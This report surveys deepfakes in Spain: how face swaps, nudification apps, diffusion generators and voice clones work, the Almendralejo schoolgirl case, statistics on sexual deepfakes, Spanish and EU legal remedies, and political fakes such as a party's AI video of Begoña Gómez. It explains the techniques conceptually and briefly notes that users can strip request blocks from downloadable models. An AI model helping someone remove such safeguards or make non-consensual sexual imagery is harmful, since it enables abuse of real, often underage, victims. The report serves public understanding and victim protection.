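# Isabel Rubio's El País reporting on deepfakes, their victims and how to spot them

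## Who is Isabel Rubio, and what has she reported about deepfakes?

Isabel Rubio covers technology, including deepfakes, for the Spanish newspaper El País. Deepfakes are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the kind of machine learning used to make the fakes, with "fake". It spread from late 2017, when an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Fundéu, a foundation that advises Spanish-language media on usage, prefers *ultrafalso* (Magallón, 2025), but Spanish headlines often keep the English word.

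This section has no dated list of Rubio's articles because no article with her byline was available. For the same reason, it is unclear which victims, lawyers, police officers, researchers or companies she has interviewed, and what her own views are. The evidence on deepfakes that follows comes from independent sources, not from her reporting.

Several El País reporters have covered deepfakes, so it is easy to credit Rubio with her colleagues' articles, which are not evidence of how she works. Raúl Limón wrote one published on 18 September 2023, as news spread of fake nudes of schoolgirls in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain. StopVAW's *Spain* (2023), a notice on a website about violence against women, drew on his article and gave its title in English as *From Rosalia to the Institute*. Rosalía is a pop star and an *instituto* is a secondary school, so the title refers to the move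 from celebrities to pupils. María R. Sahuquillo wrote the paper's report of 5 February 2024 on plans in Brussels to treat sexual deepfakes of minors as child pornography.

### How the fakes are made

"Deepfake" covers several techniques. They differ a good deal in what the maker has to supply, and this decides who can become a target.

The first deepfakes were face swaps. *Audio-visual fake history*, a Spanish study of the origins of these fakes, defines a deepfake as a video that lays one person's face over another person's body, made with free and easy-to-use algorithms. The early programs relied on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from that list. To put B's face on A's body, the program cuts the faces out of footage of both people and trains one shared encoder, E, and two decoders, D_A and D_B. Training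 adjusts all three until D_A(E(x)) is close to x for every picture x of A, and D_B(E(y)) is close to y for every picture y of B.

The swap works because both faces share one encoder, so the numbers it produces tend to capture what the faces have in common, such as the angle of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light. Whatever makes B look like B ends up in B's decoder. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of A, x, and decodes it with B's decoder. The output, D_B(E(x)), is B's face with A's expression. The program then pastes this face into the frame and blends the edges and the colour.

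This method typically needs hundreds or thousands of pictures of each person's face and many hours of computing. That helps explain why the first victims were actresses, whose films and interviews supplied the pictures. Newer programs don't need separate training for each victim. A face-recognition network turns one photo into a numerical description of the person's identity, and a second network, trained beforehand on a large collection of faces, uses it to alter the face in the target video. One clear photo can be enough, although results get worse when the head turns far to the side or a hand passes in front of the face.

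A deepfake maker can also adapt an image generator to a particular person by training it a little more on a few photos, until it ties that face to a chosen word. The user can then include that word in any description of a scene. Narvali, Skorburg and Goldenberg write in *Cyberbullying girls with AI porn* that this takes three to five photos and very little technical knowledge, and that amateurs can now rival the costly computer effects of professionals. Almost anyone with a social media account has published five photos, so an ordinary teenager is as exposed as an actress, at least in terms of the photos needed.

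A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, reported that the Spanish images of September 2023 were made from photos girls had posted on social media. Current apps usually mark the area that clothing covers, discard those pixels, and use a neural network to generate new ones that match the surrounding skin tone, posture and light. The network has no information about the body under the clothes, so it generates a plausible one based on its training images. The face, the hair and often the room still come from the real photo, so people recognise the victim even though the nude body is invented.

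The older crime of spreading someone's intimate photos required real photos, so a person who had never taken any could feel reasonably safe from it. Nudification removes that protection. It also raises a legal difficulty, since a law about private images may not clearly cover a fabricated nude.

Fully generated images and video are made without source footage. Most generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a real picture, and a network estimates that noise. The noisy picture is x_t = a_t·x_0 + b_t·ε, where x_0 is the original, ε is the noise, and the weights a_t and b_t shift from nearly all picture to nearly all noise as the step number t rises. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between ε and its estimate. After a very large number of these adjustments, the process can run in reverse. The software starts with pure noise and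 repeatedly subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, often for tens of steps, while a text description steers each estimate. A video generator processes a whole block of frames together this way, so that a face or a jacket stays the same from one moment to the next.

The input can be a single sentence. A deepfake in the strict sense also requires a real person's likeness, which comes either from the training data, if the person is famous enough, or from a photo used as the opening frame. Many commercial services try to block requests for real people. Those blocks matter less for models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, because the user can remove them.

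Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings. One common design uses three neural networks. The first reduces a sample of the voice to a list of numbers that captures its timbre, the second combines those numbers with a written text to plan how the sentence will sound, and the third turns the plan into audio. The maker can thus type words that the speaker never said. In a variant called voice conversion, the maker speaks the sentence and the software replaces the timbre but keeps the words, timing and emphasis, which suits live phone calls. A few seconds of clean speech may be enough for a rough copy, and longer samples help with accent and intonation.

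Acción Cultural Española (2024) dates wider public awareness of Spanish voice actors' worries about AI to 15 May 2023, when the association La General de Locutores published contract clauses on the subject. PASAVE, a platform of voice artists' associations and unions, asked for legal certainty, arguing that performers had signed over rights in their recordings for other purposes and had not agreed to the training of AI systems without payment. That dispute is mostly about the large collections of speech used to train general voice models. A forger who already has such a model needs only a short sample of someone's voice, which can come from a voice message or an online video, so better contracts for dubbing actors would not prevent this kind of forgery.

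Deepfake makers also combine these techniques. They commonly take real footage of a speaker, add a cloned voice, and redraw only the mouth to match the new words, so most of the picture, including the background, clothes and gestures, is authentic. *El lado oscuro de los avatares generados con inteligencia artificial* (Suñé Cano and Fernández Alonso, 2025) therefore treats altered video, audio and images as a single problem of privacy, consent and exploitation.

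### What was circulating in Spain by 2024

García-Ull (2021) reviewed deepfake technology in *Deepfakes* and called it the next challenge in detecting false news. A team at the Carlos III University of Madrid later examined the form and content of viral disinformation in Spain that came from the illicit use of AI tools, and published the work in the journal of OberCom, a Portuguese centre for media research. The university's news service announced the results on 23 May 2024 (UC3M, 2024). The team found that most of the deepfakes that spread through social media featured politicians and artists, and that they were often linked to current news.

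The Carlos III study is good evidence about deepfakes that spread publicly but provides almost none about those shared privately, so it doesn't show that politicians and artists are the main victims. It included only fakes that went viral, and people who make a false video of a party leader want it to spread as widely as possible. The Almendralejo images circulated in a school and in groups on a messaging app. They harmed the girls among people who knew them, but a researcher collecting popular hoaxes from social networks would have been unlikely to find them.

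*Audio-visual fake history* gives a different picture. It combined a survey of the literature on the origins of deepfakes with a statistical analysis of Google searches in Spain, and concluded that deepfakes serve to discredit and insult women, who appear in erotic scenes, while men give humorous or political speeches. Searches are also an imperfect measure, since they show what people look for, not how many fakes exist or how many people they hurt. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. "Artists" includes both singers whose faces someone has put into pornographic videos and singers in harmless parodies, so a count by profession can hide differences in how deepfakes depict women and men.

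Later work from the same university may explain the link with the news cycle. Raúl Magallón, who teaches communication there, studied how false stories develop after sudden events, including the floods known in Spain as the DANA, a weather term. Ideological disinformation began to circulate more strongly from the third day. In his account, people are bewildered at first, and polarisation and political exploitation follow, with AI now playing a leading role. A forger who needs only a photo and a sentence, rather than weeks of footage and computing, can publish while the story is still running. A later study, *Deepfakes and Fact-checking*, also links the growing number of deepfakes to easily accessible online tools.

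The Carlos III findings are now dated, especially on the quality of the fakes. In June 2026, Arrilucea (2026) wrote in *¿Sabes distinguir si estas caras son reales o hechas con IA?* that AI no longer produces people with six fingers or deformed faces. The same month, Pastor (2026) reported in *El mayor experto del mundo en identificar deepfakes tiene un gran problema* that Hany Farid, one of the best-known forensic specialists in the field, can no longer identify deepfakes himself.

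## Whom do sexual deepfakes harm, and how?

Most known victims of sexual deepfakes are women and girls. The best-documented case in Spain is that of the schoolgirls of Almendralejo, because it reached a court and a legal scholar has published an account of the ruling. Victims in the other Spanish cases include adults, celebrities and at least one man, and the people who made the fakes seem to have had quite different motives.

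### The Almendralejo case

In August or September 2023, a group of underage boys in Almendralejo made fake nudes of twenty local girls aged 11 to 15. According to *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* (Sánchez Benítez, 2025), the boys found at least two nudification apps through links on Telegram, took ordinary photos from the girls' social media profiles, ran them through the apps and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups.

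Some girls found out about the deepfakes from other pupils. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm involving AI, has an extract citing El País about a 14-year-old who came back from the first day of term to hear from a boy that he had seen a naked photo of her. Another girl felt she had to defend herself to her parents and swore, truthfully, that she had done nothing.

Miriam al-Adib, a gynaecologist in the town and mother of four girls, learned of the images when one of her daughters showed her one on a phone. She said it was so realistic that she would have believed it if she had not known her daughter's body, according to *Revealed Names Linked to Clothoff, the Deepfake Pornography App*, a Guardian article carried by Magzter. Al-Adib raised the matter on Instagram, where she already had a large following. *The Almendralejo case* (Rodriguez Martinez and Rosado, 2023)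 recounts how Rosado, a journalist, came across a live broadcast about it while browsing one Sunday.

The number of known victims grew after that. A police spokeswoman first spoke of 11 statements from girls, and there were reports of attempted blackmail, according to the Ecuadorian news site Primicias in *España*. The prosecutor later received a 200-page police file with about twenty complaints from families, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported in *Una fiscalía busca determinar si la creación de imágenes de desnudos*. One mother told Reuters that the slow start was because many girls were having anxiety attacks in silence, afraid to speak and be blamed, according to Scottish Legal News in *Court punishes schoolboys for spreading AI deepfakes of girls*.

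On 20 June 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz found fifteen boys responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography. The child pornography offence covers realistic fakes as well as real pictures. Police first investigated the case as a suspected invasion of privacy, but neither offence in the ruling is a privacy offence.

Each boy received a year of supervised probation, with classes on sex and relationships, responsible use of technology, and gender equality. The court returned the boys' phones after a factory reset to remove the images. A reset deletes only the copies on those phones, and al-Adib feared that the pictures had already reached pornographic sites that nobody in the town knew about.

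The ruling offers the girls very little. Sánchez Benítez was surprised that it didn't mention compensation, and he doesn't know whether the families sought it elsewhere or gave it up. The data protection agency later fined one of the boys, but fines go to the state, not to the girls.

The judgment is a weaker precedent than Manchado and Ejerique (2026) suggest in *Qué pasó con Almendralejo, el primer gran caso 'deepfake'*, where they call it pioneering and say that it and the fine set a precedent. The boys accepted the charges, so no defence lawyer contested the prosecution's reading of the law at a trial.

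### Other victims and other motives

The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes of 18 Minors Spark Investigation in Almería* (2026) describes a similar case in south-east Spain. In March 2026 the province's cybercrime prosecutor revealed an investigation into fake nudes of at least 18 girls at one secondary school. The app was ClothOff, one of the two that the boys in Almendralejo had used two and a half years earlier. The source is an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, where AI writes the summaries, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, the Badajoz ruling dealt with fifteen users, but the app remained available to pupils elsewhere.

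By February 2026, people no longer needed a specialised app to make sexual deepfakes. A report published that month by the Spanish prime minister's office (La Moncloa, 2026) lists a French criminal investigation into X over sexual deepfakes and a European Commission inquiry involving Grok, the chatbot built into X. It warns that TikTok, X and Instagram may be multiplying crimes against minors by making sexual content involving them easier to create and spread.

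Nobody has published a good account of why the Almendralejo boys did it. Blackmail came up early in the police inquiry, but the ruling, as Sánchez Benítez reports it, contains no conviction for it. In a Valencia case that became public in July 2025, the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces, said it was investigating a 17-year-old on suspicion of making fake nudes of girls he knew from school in order to sell the images. Sixteen young women had complained. The first had gone to the police months before, after finding fakes of herself on an account that someone had opened in her name.

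Attention is another motive. In May 2023 a male musician posted doctored photos of the singer Rosalía on Instagram. She said publicly that they were fake and accused him of sexualising her to promote himself. Martínez Sánchez (2023), in *El discurso sobre el revenge porn en la prensa*, used the episode as a case study of how newspapers write about "revenge porn", a practice that she says has grown and changed as AI tools became widely available. The label fits the Spanish cases badly because it suggests a former partner leaking a real photo out of spite. Rosalía's case involved a colleague, the school cases involved classmates, and there was no real photo to leak in any of them.

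Millions of people heard Rosalía's denial within hours, and the man who had posted the pictures was known from the start. A 12-year-old schoolgirl has no comparable way to tell her whole school that a picture is false, and she may not know who made it.

The actor and director Santiago Segura was also a target. In August 2026 the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Images Used to Harass Spanish Actor Santiago Segura* (2026) recorded that a woman had used AI to make fake intimate images of him and his wife and had spread them on social media, which caused him significant distress. The case shows that women can make sexual deepfakes and men can be their targets, but it is only one case, and one of the two people in the images is a woman.

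Some people make sexual deepfakes to punish others for speaking out. Martone, who runs a non-profit organisation in the United States, was campaigning for a law that would let victims sue those who knowingly share sexual deepfakes. When the bill reached the Senate, an anonymous account began posting explicit fakes of Martone on X, according to El Cronista's *La batalla legal contra las imágenes falsas creadas con inteligencia artificial*. Women in politics face something similar. Martínez Collado (2026), in *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa*, reports that an investigation by the group Agora Digitale Transformation found they were 33 times as likely to be targeted as their male colleagues. The ratio does not show what share of either group was targeted.

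### Where the 96% figure comes from

Articles about deepfakes often state that 96% of them are pornographic. Gonzalo (2024), writing in the Spanish journalism review *Cuadernos de Periodistas*, takes the figure from a 2019 report by Deeptrace, a company that developed software to detect deepfakes. In that report, Deeptrace claimed that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic and made without consent, and that AI pornography harmed only women.

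The 96% figure is a share of the 14,678 deepfake videos that Deeptrace found online, not of victims, because one famous actress can appear in hundreds of videos. Deeptrace looked largely at YouTube and at pornographic sites specialising in deepfakes, where most of the women were actresses and singers. It did not count still images, sound recordings or anything people shared privately, so it would have missed fakes like those in Almendralejo.

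The 2019 count left out still images, and that matters a great deal. In 2020 Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, studied a nudification bot on Telegram and found that the bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women, several times the number of videos it had counted in 2019. Some later writers nevertheless apply the 96% to deepfake images in general, which Deeptrace never measured.

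A later estimate, from a 2023 report by the consumer-security website Security Hero, put the pornographic share of deepfake videos at 98%. The law student Zambrana cites the same report's counts of pornographic deepfake videos, which rose more than fivefold in a year, from 3,725 in 2022 to 21,019 in 2023. The share barely changed between the two estimates, from 96% to 98%, so it is a poor guide to how fast the problem is growing.

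The newer figures measure other things. In November 2026, *'Deepfakes' sexuales* (Ortueta, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster RTVE, said that sexual images of at least 161,038 women in Spain had been shared without their consent. The total includes both real and manipulated images, so it indicates the scale of image abuse but not the number of deepfake victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 British survey whose title gives its main results, *Behind the Deepfake: 8% Create; 90% Concerned*. The 8% is the share of people who had made deepfakes, including harmless ones.

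"96% of deepfakes are pornographic" is best read as a finding about public video in 2019. The weaker claim, that sexual fakes dominate the videos people can find online and that nearly all of them depict women, has better support. Two counts four years apart agree that sexual fakes dominate, and Sánchez Benítez reports that women make up more than 90% of victims according to studies. The trade also shows little sign of dying out. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and it cites a 2025 article by Silverman and Mantzarlis, *AI Nudifiers Continue to Reach Millions and Make Millions*.

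### Why a known fake still harms

A fake nude can harm the victim even when everybody knows it is fake. Sánchez Benítez thinks the privacy offences are the wrong tool for deepfakes, because a fabricated picture exposes no real intimacy. In his view the injury is to moral integrity, since the picture turns a person into an object for other people's use. The Badajoz court described the effect on the girls as humiliation and distress. Pupils can cause both by passing on a classmate's picture and laughing at her, even if they know it is fake.

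The Almendralejo case supports him. The whole country knew the images were fakes by the time the Guardian spoke to al-Adib, but the newspaper reports that while they were circulating, girls refused to go to school, had panic attacks, or faced blackmail and public bullying. Blackmail in particular can work even if very few people would believe the image, because the victim can't be sure that a grandparent or a future employer would know it was fake. In June 2023, a few months before the Spanish case, the FBI had warned that criminals were increasingly using AI to make explicit images for blackmail.

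Fake images seem to do harm even when they are crude. *Fake images, Real Effects* (Barrientos-Báez, Piñeiro Otero and Porto Renó, 2024) analysed fake images used to discredit women politicians, most of them crude. A crude montage is unlikely to convince many voters that it is real, but it can still attach a sexual picture to a woman's name and show other women what to expect if they stand for office. One of the women in Martínez Collado's article calls it a way of disciplining all of them.

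Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, in *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, argue that generative AI changes the nature of the harm. Leaking a photo wrongs a woman by exposing something private, whereas making a deepfake means using a creative tool to invent a sexual scene and put a real woman in it, and the harm to her feelings and reputation comes from that invention. Their evidence is 12 interviews in Mexico with survivors, lawyers, activists, technologists and researchers. That is enough to describe kinds of harm, but far too little to establish how common each one is, or whether victims of fakes suffer more or less than victims of real leaks.

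The authorities' reaction can add to the harm. Carla Galeote, a 25-year-old lawyer and feminist commentator in Spain, went to the police after finding that someone had made a deepfake of her. In a February 2026 interview with Reuters, which Internazionale carried as *Spanish feminist targeted by AI fakes wants stricter online regulations* (2026), she said the answer she got at the police station was worse than the deepfake itself. Her legal training did not get her a better one. She was an adult with a single complaint, whereas the Almendralejo families had arrived as a group, with about twenty complaints, child victims and the national press behind them.

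## What can a victim do under Spanish and European law?

An adult in Spain who finds a fake nude of herself online can ask for its removal, go to the police and sue for damages. But Spain has no specific criminal offence for deepfakes, and the bill that would have created one lapsed in October 2026, when the government called an early election. The remedies described here do not come from Rubio's articles.

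### An adult's options, step by step

A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network should first save the evidence, because the post may vanish once she complains. She needs the picture, the whole page, the web address, the account name and the date. Spanish courts accept digital files as evidence, and the judge decides how much weight to give them. A plain screenshot is weak if the other side disputes it. The Supreme Court noted in 2015 that online conversations are easy to fake, and it put the burden of proving them genuine on the person who relies on them. A notary's record of the page is harder to dispute, although it won't show who made the picture.

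Next she can report the post to the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to offer a simple electronic way of reporting illegal content and to tell the person who complained what they decided. A precise notice also puts pressure on the platform, because a host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Reporting is usually the fastest route, but the Act requires only a timely and careful decision, with no fixed deadline, and taking down one post doesn't remove copies elsewhere. In February 2026 the Spanish government wanted to go further and make platform executives criminally liable for failing to remove illegal content, according to the Reuters report in Internazionale.

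If the platform refuses or stalls, Ana can turn to the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), which runs a free urgent channel for sexual or violent images published without consent. The legal basis is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on the use of personal data, including photos of identifiable people. The agency assesses the request and can order a site to remove the picture without waiting for an ordinary complaint to be resolved. It cannot award Ana damages, and it has little power over a site outside the EU that ignores it. An order to a website also won't delete copies on phones and in private chats.

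She can also report a crime to the police, a prosecutor or a court. Prosecutors and judges then decide which offence applies, if any does. A criminal case has two advantages over the other routes: investigators can seek the data behind an anonymous account, and since 2022 a judge has been able to order the provisional removal of illegal content at the start of a case, or block it if the host is abroad. A conviction can also include compensation. But an officer may see no crime in a fake picture, and Ana's case may stop there, as Galeote's experience at the police station suggests.

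Finally, Organic Law 1/1982, which protects the right to honour, privacy and one's own image, gives Ana four years to sue whoever made or spread the picture. *How to combat deepfakes and other synthetic content (III)*, by Pina Sánchez, discusses this law and the renewed debate over whether such traditional tools are enough. Once Ana proves an unlawful interference, the law presumes that it harmed her. A civil judge sets the damages according to how serious the interference was and how widely the picture spread, and can order the defendant to stop.

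Ana needs a defendant she can name, money for a lawyer, and some prospect that the defendant can pay. The defendant may also argue that the 1982 law doesn't cover an invented body, because it refers to capturing, reproducing or publishing a person's image. That argument looks weak when the face is plainly hers.

### The €1,200 fine

In 2025 the AEPD fined someone for a sexual deepfake. It was the first time the agency had punished the creation and sharing of fake sexual images made with AI, according to *The AEPD sanctions the creation of sexual deepfakes generated with AI* (Viaplana, 2026), an article on a software company's blog.

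The agency reasoned that an altered picture is still personal data if people can identify the person in it. Anyone who makes or shares such a picture is therefore processing personal data and needs a legal basis, such as consent. The person fined had none. This reasoning avoids the problem that divides criminal lawyers, because under the GDPR it makes no difference that the body is false.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who showed a fake to one friend might not be covered. The exemption doesn't cover publication to an indefinite number of people online, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003.

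The agency opened the case on 20 September 2023 after press reports, and a victim filed her own complaint on 2 October, according to *Spain issues first EU fine for AI generated fake nude under GDPR* on the news summary site Particle News. The decision came about two years later. The agency hid the name and age of the person it fined in the public version, so the link to Almendralejo is a reasonable inference and not an established fact, as is the common assumption that the person was one of the boys in the criminal case.

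The fine started at €2,000. Spanish administrative law takes 20% off for admitting responsibility and another 20% for paying early, both calculated on the original sum, which leaves €1,200. *Misuse of deepfakes in Spain*, by the law firm ECIJA, calls that clearly insufficient and derisory, given that the fakes were sexual and the victims seem to have been minors.

ECIJA has a point about deterrence, since the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million for this kind of infringement and an adult with a salary could treat €1,200 as a minor expense. But the regulation also requires fines to be proportionate, and this one fell on a private individual, possibly a teenager, rather than a company. Further decisions could follow because there were several victims. However, Particle News reports that some families had received no formal notice and did not want the case revisited, so a larger fine would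 not have helped them.

### Do existing offences cover a fake image of an adult?

Spanish criminal lawyers mostly agree that spreading a fake nude of an adult can be a crime, but they disagree on which one. The choice of offence affects the penalty and who has to bring the case. Lloria García, a professor of criminal law at the University of Valencia, sets out the main positions in *Inteligencia artificial, deepfakes y violencia de género*.

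The privacy offence in Article 197.7 of the Criminal Code, the most obvious one to apply, punishes people who spread intimate images without the consent of the person shown. Lloria García thinks it doesn't cover deepfakes, because an invented scene exposes nothing real. Criminal courts also can't extend an offence by analogy to convict someone, however similar the harm.

Danielle Citron, an American privacy law scholar, takes a broader view of privacy. She argues that a fake destroys a woman's control over her sexual identity, and that the damage depends on whether people can believe the picture rather than on whether it is true. Lloria García answers that this is really an argument about protecting identity. That answer seems right as a reading of the Spanish article, even if Citron describes the harm better than the article.

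A second group would use the offences against honour. Ángeles Jareño Leal argues that lawmakers wrote the offence against moral integrity for direct attacks on a person, not for technological fictions, so she would treat sexual deepfakes as serious insults. Serious insult carries only a fine, and Ana would normally have to bring a private prosecution, with a lawyer.

Lloria García prefers to treat sexual deepfakes as an offence against moral integrity, because she thinks they injure more than the woman's reputation. Article 173 of the Criminal Code punishes degrading treatment that seriously harms moral integrity with six months to two years in prison. A 2013 Supreme Court judgment lists the factors for deciding whether the harm is serious: how long the treatment lasted, how intense it was, its physical and mental effects, and the victim's sex, age and health. She thinks sexual deepfakes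 can meet that standard.

The Badajoz ruling on the Almendralejo images is little help to Ana, since those victims were children and the court's legal reasoning is unknown.

There is also a newer harassment offence that covers using someone's image to open fake profiles. It could apply to a case like the one in Valencia, where someone posted fakes on an account in the victim's name, but it would not cover a picture circulated from the maker's own account.

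The moral integrity argument is the most convincing of these, at least for a realistic picture that spreads widely. It is weaker for a crude image sent to two friends, because a defence lawyer can dispute how serious the harm was. Lloria García objects that each existing offence covers only part of the wrong, so similar victims may get different results depending on the charge.

Spanish police already investigate fake nudes. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Nude Images of 22 Women Lead to Criminal Investigation* (2026) reports that the Guardia Civil identified two men in Silleda, in north-west Spain, over fakes made from the women's social media photos. The AI-written summary mentions both privacy and moral integrity, so it doesn't make clear which offence the investigators had in mind.

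### If the victim or the maker is a child

If Ana were 15, prosecutors could use the child pornography offence in Article 189. It covers realistic images of a minor in explicit sexual conduct, or of a minor's sexual organs if made mainly for sexual purposes. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the picture shows a real body. An adult who distributes such material faces one to five years in prison, and more if the child is under 16.

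Even here some doubt remains. Lloria García cites a May 2025 judgment of the provincial court in Almería as one of many that apply the offence to highly realistic fakes, but she doesn't agree with applying it in every case. A boy who made a picture as a cruel joke could also deny that its purpose was mainly sexual. In January 2026 the Spanish government asked prosecutors whether certain AI-generated material could amount to child pornography, and the Chief Prosecutor's Office said it was reviewing the request, according to the news site Spain in English (2026).

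If the victim is a minor, parents and teachers should not forward the picture to each other as proof, because having or sharing child pornography is itself a crime. It is safer to note where the picture is and show the police the phone. A victim of 14 or over can use the AEPD's urgent channel herself, and parents can act for a younger child. The public prosecutor can also go to court to protect a minor's image.

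The maker's age matters even more, because makers aged 14 to 17 come under the juvenile justice law. A prosecutor leads the investigation, and a juvenile judge chooses measures such as probation or classes instead of adult penalties. The parents share liability for damages. The prosecutor normally claims compensation for the victim, unless her family waives it or decides to sue separately.

A child under 14 has no criminal responsibility in Spain. The prosecutor can refer the child to the protection services but can't seek a punishment, however harmful the pictures are. The victim's family can still sue the child's parents under the Civil Code, and the parents escape liability only if they prove they took proper care to prevent the harm. A platform can remove the pictures, or the AEPD can order their removal, whatever the maker's age, so removal may be the only quick remedy in such a case.

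### The two bills that would have changed Spanish law

In March 2025 the government approved a bill to protect minors in digital environments, though its deepfake offence covered victims of any age. A new Article 173 bis would have set a prison term of one to two years for spreading, showing or passing on a realistic fake of someone's body or voice in a sexual or seriously degrading situation. It would have applied only to people who acted without the victim's permission and intended to undermine the victim's moral integrity. If the fake reached many people online, the sentence would have come from the upper half of the range, roughly eighteen months to two years.

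In 2023, one parliamentary group tried to place deepfakes among the privacy offences, and the left-wing group Sumar tried to have them treated as insults. The 2025 bill classes them as offences against moral integrity, as Lloria García recommends.

The main benefit of the new offence would have been to give prosecutors an obvious charge for a fake of an adult. It would have changed the penalties less, raising only the minimum, because degrading treatment already carries up to two years. It would have punished only distribution, so a person who made a fake and kept it would have committed no offence under the new article.

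The bill's intent requirement could have made it harder to act against people who spread deepfakes for money. The explanatory text mentions this motive, but the article requires an intention to undermine the victim's moral integrity. A seller could have argued that he only wanted to be paid, although a court might still have inferred the intention from what he did.

The second bill would have reformed the 1982 civil law. In January 2026, ECIJA described the draft as the first to list AI-generated or AI-altered images and voices as an unlawful interference with a person's rights. The draft went out to consultation, and the cabinet approved the bill on 7 July 2026. It treated the use of a manipulated image or voice without consent as illegitimate, according to *La reforma de la ley del derecho al honor* (Martínez Collado, 2026). Público reported that the bill was going through parliament. Under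 the bill, Ana could have sued without first arguing over whether an invented body counts as her image. The wording isn't limited to sexual fakes, so it might also have helped people in disputes such as Begoña Gómez's complaint over a political party's AI video.

On 5 October 2026 the prime minister called an election for 29 November, which meant dissolving parliament. Both elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) and laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral* (2026) list the protection of minors on social networks among the measures that lapsed. That description matches the bill containing the deepfake offence.

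Neither outlet mentions the honour-law reform in its headline or summary, but it almost certainly lapsed too. Under the rules of Congress, dissolution ends all pending bills, and parliament would have had to pass this one within three months, over the summer, to save it. A new government that wants either reform will have to present it again, and until then Ana has to rely on the older laws.

### What European law adds

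Spain has until 14 June 2027 to bring its laws into line with the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and domestic violence. Article 5 requires member states to criminalise making or altering material so that a person seems to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause them serious harm.

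The directive requires likely harm, whereas the lapsed Spanish bill also required an intention to undermine moral integrity, so copying the bill word for word might not satisfy the directive. In other respects the bill was broader, because it covered voices and degrading scenes with no sexual content and could apply to someone who passed a fake to one other person. A picture of Ana standing naked is a difficult case under the directive, which refers to sexually explicit *activities*.

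Ana can't bring a new charge against the maker under the directive today, because an EU directive can't by itself make a private person criminally liable. Spain has to pass a law or show that its existing offences already meet the directive's requirements.

Separately, the EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

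The AI Act mainly regulates companies and institutions, as Lloria García points out, and generally places no duties on someone who uses an app privately. Ana could complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, but the ban doesn't entitle her to damages or remove existing pictures. The Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, would worry an established company but may matter much less to an anonymous operator outside the EU. The ban is only three days old, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice.

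## How are fakes used in politics, and how can people spot them?

Political fakes include hoaxes, jokes, and propaganda that a party or government publishes under its own name. One of Spain's two biggest parties openly published the most disputed fake of the country's 2026 election campaign. People can no longer rely on spotting flaws in a good fake, so the safest check is usually to find out where it came from. The cases and tips below come from other journalists and from researchers, not from Rubio.

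### Hoaxes, satire and open propaganda

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. According to UC3M, viral fakes in Spain have shown leaders such as Trump and Macron taking drugs or behaving immorally.

Satire depends on the audience noticing the fake. For Spain's 2019 elections, a YouTube channel called Face to Fake made an obvious one by putting the main candidates' faces on the opening titles of the television series *The A-Team*.

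Open propaganda doesn't need to fool anyone either. Five days after the power cut that hit Spain in April 2025, the White House's official account published an AI image of Donald Trump dressed as the pope, and soon afterwards one of him as a Jedi. Magallón argues that political actors use fiction and memes like these as an alternative to facts and critical journalism. Fact-checkers can do little about such images because the images contain no factual claim to refute. Researchers have also paid them less attention. Quevedo-Redondo, Berrocal-Gonzalo and Martín-Jiménez (2026) note that much of the work on synthetic media in politics has focused on deception.

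Fakes are hard to sort by their makers' intentions because those intentions get lost when people share them. Anyone can post ten seconds of a satirical video without the joke. A written notice helps only while it stays attached and people can read it. In 2024 the Spanish party Ciudadanos used an AI-made campaign image with a notice in small print, which is easy to miss on a phone or crop out. Gonzalo describes a fake photo that had no notice, and several posts that repeated it and a fake video without adding one.

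### The Popular Party's video of Begoña Gómez

In October 2026, about five weeks before the general election, the conservative Popular Party (PP) posted a video in which AI doubles of six people linked to the Socialist Party seem to confess to scandals. EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026) names them as Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez; former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero; José Luis Ábalos; Santos Cerdán; Leire Díez; and Montse Mínguez.

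Gómez's double says that if it is *zurdo* to have a university chair thanks to a husband who is prime minister, then she is a *zurda*. The word means left-handed and is slang for a left-winger. Few people would take this for a real confession, but it still alleges that she owed the chair to her marriage. EITB had reported in May 2026 that Guardia Civil investigators found that the creation of the chair followed the rules. A viewer who knows the video is fake can still come away believing the allegation. It is unclear whether the video had an AI notice.

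The PP did not deny making the video. Barrionuevo's *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE* (2026) reports that PP spokesman Borja Sémper praised the idea's originality, while the Socialists called it "lamentable" and considered legal action. The PP also justified the video as criticism of Sánchez's hypocrisy, according to El Plural's *El PP traspasa todos los límites* (2026).

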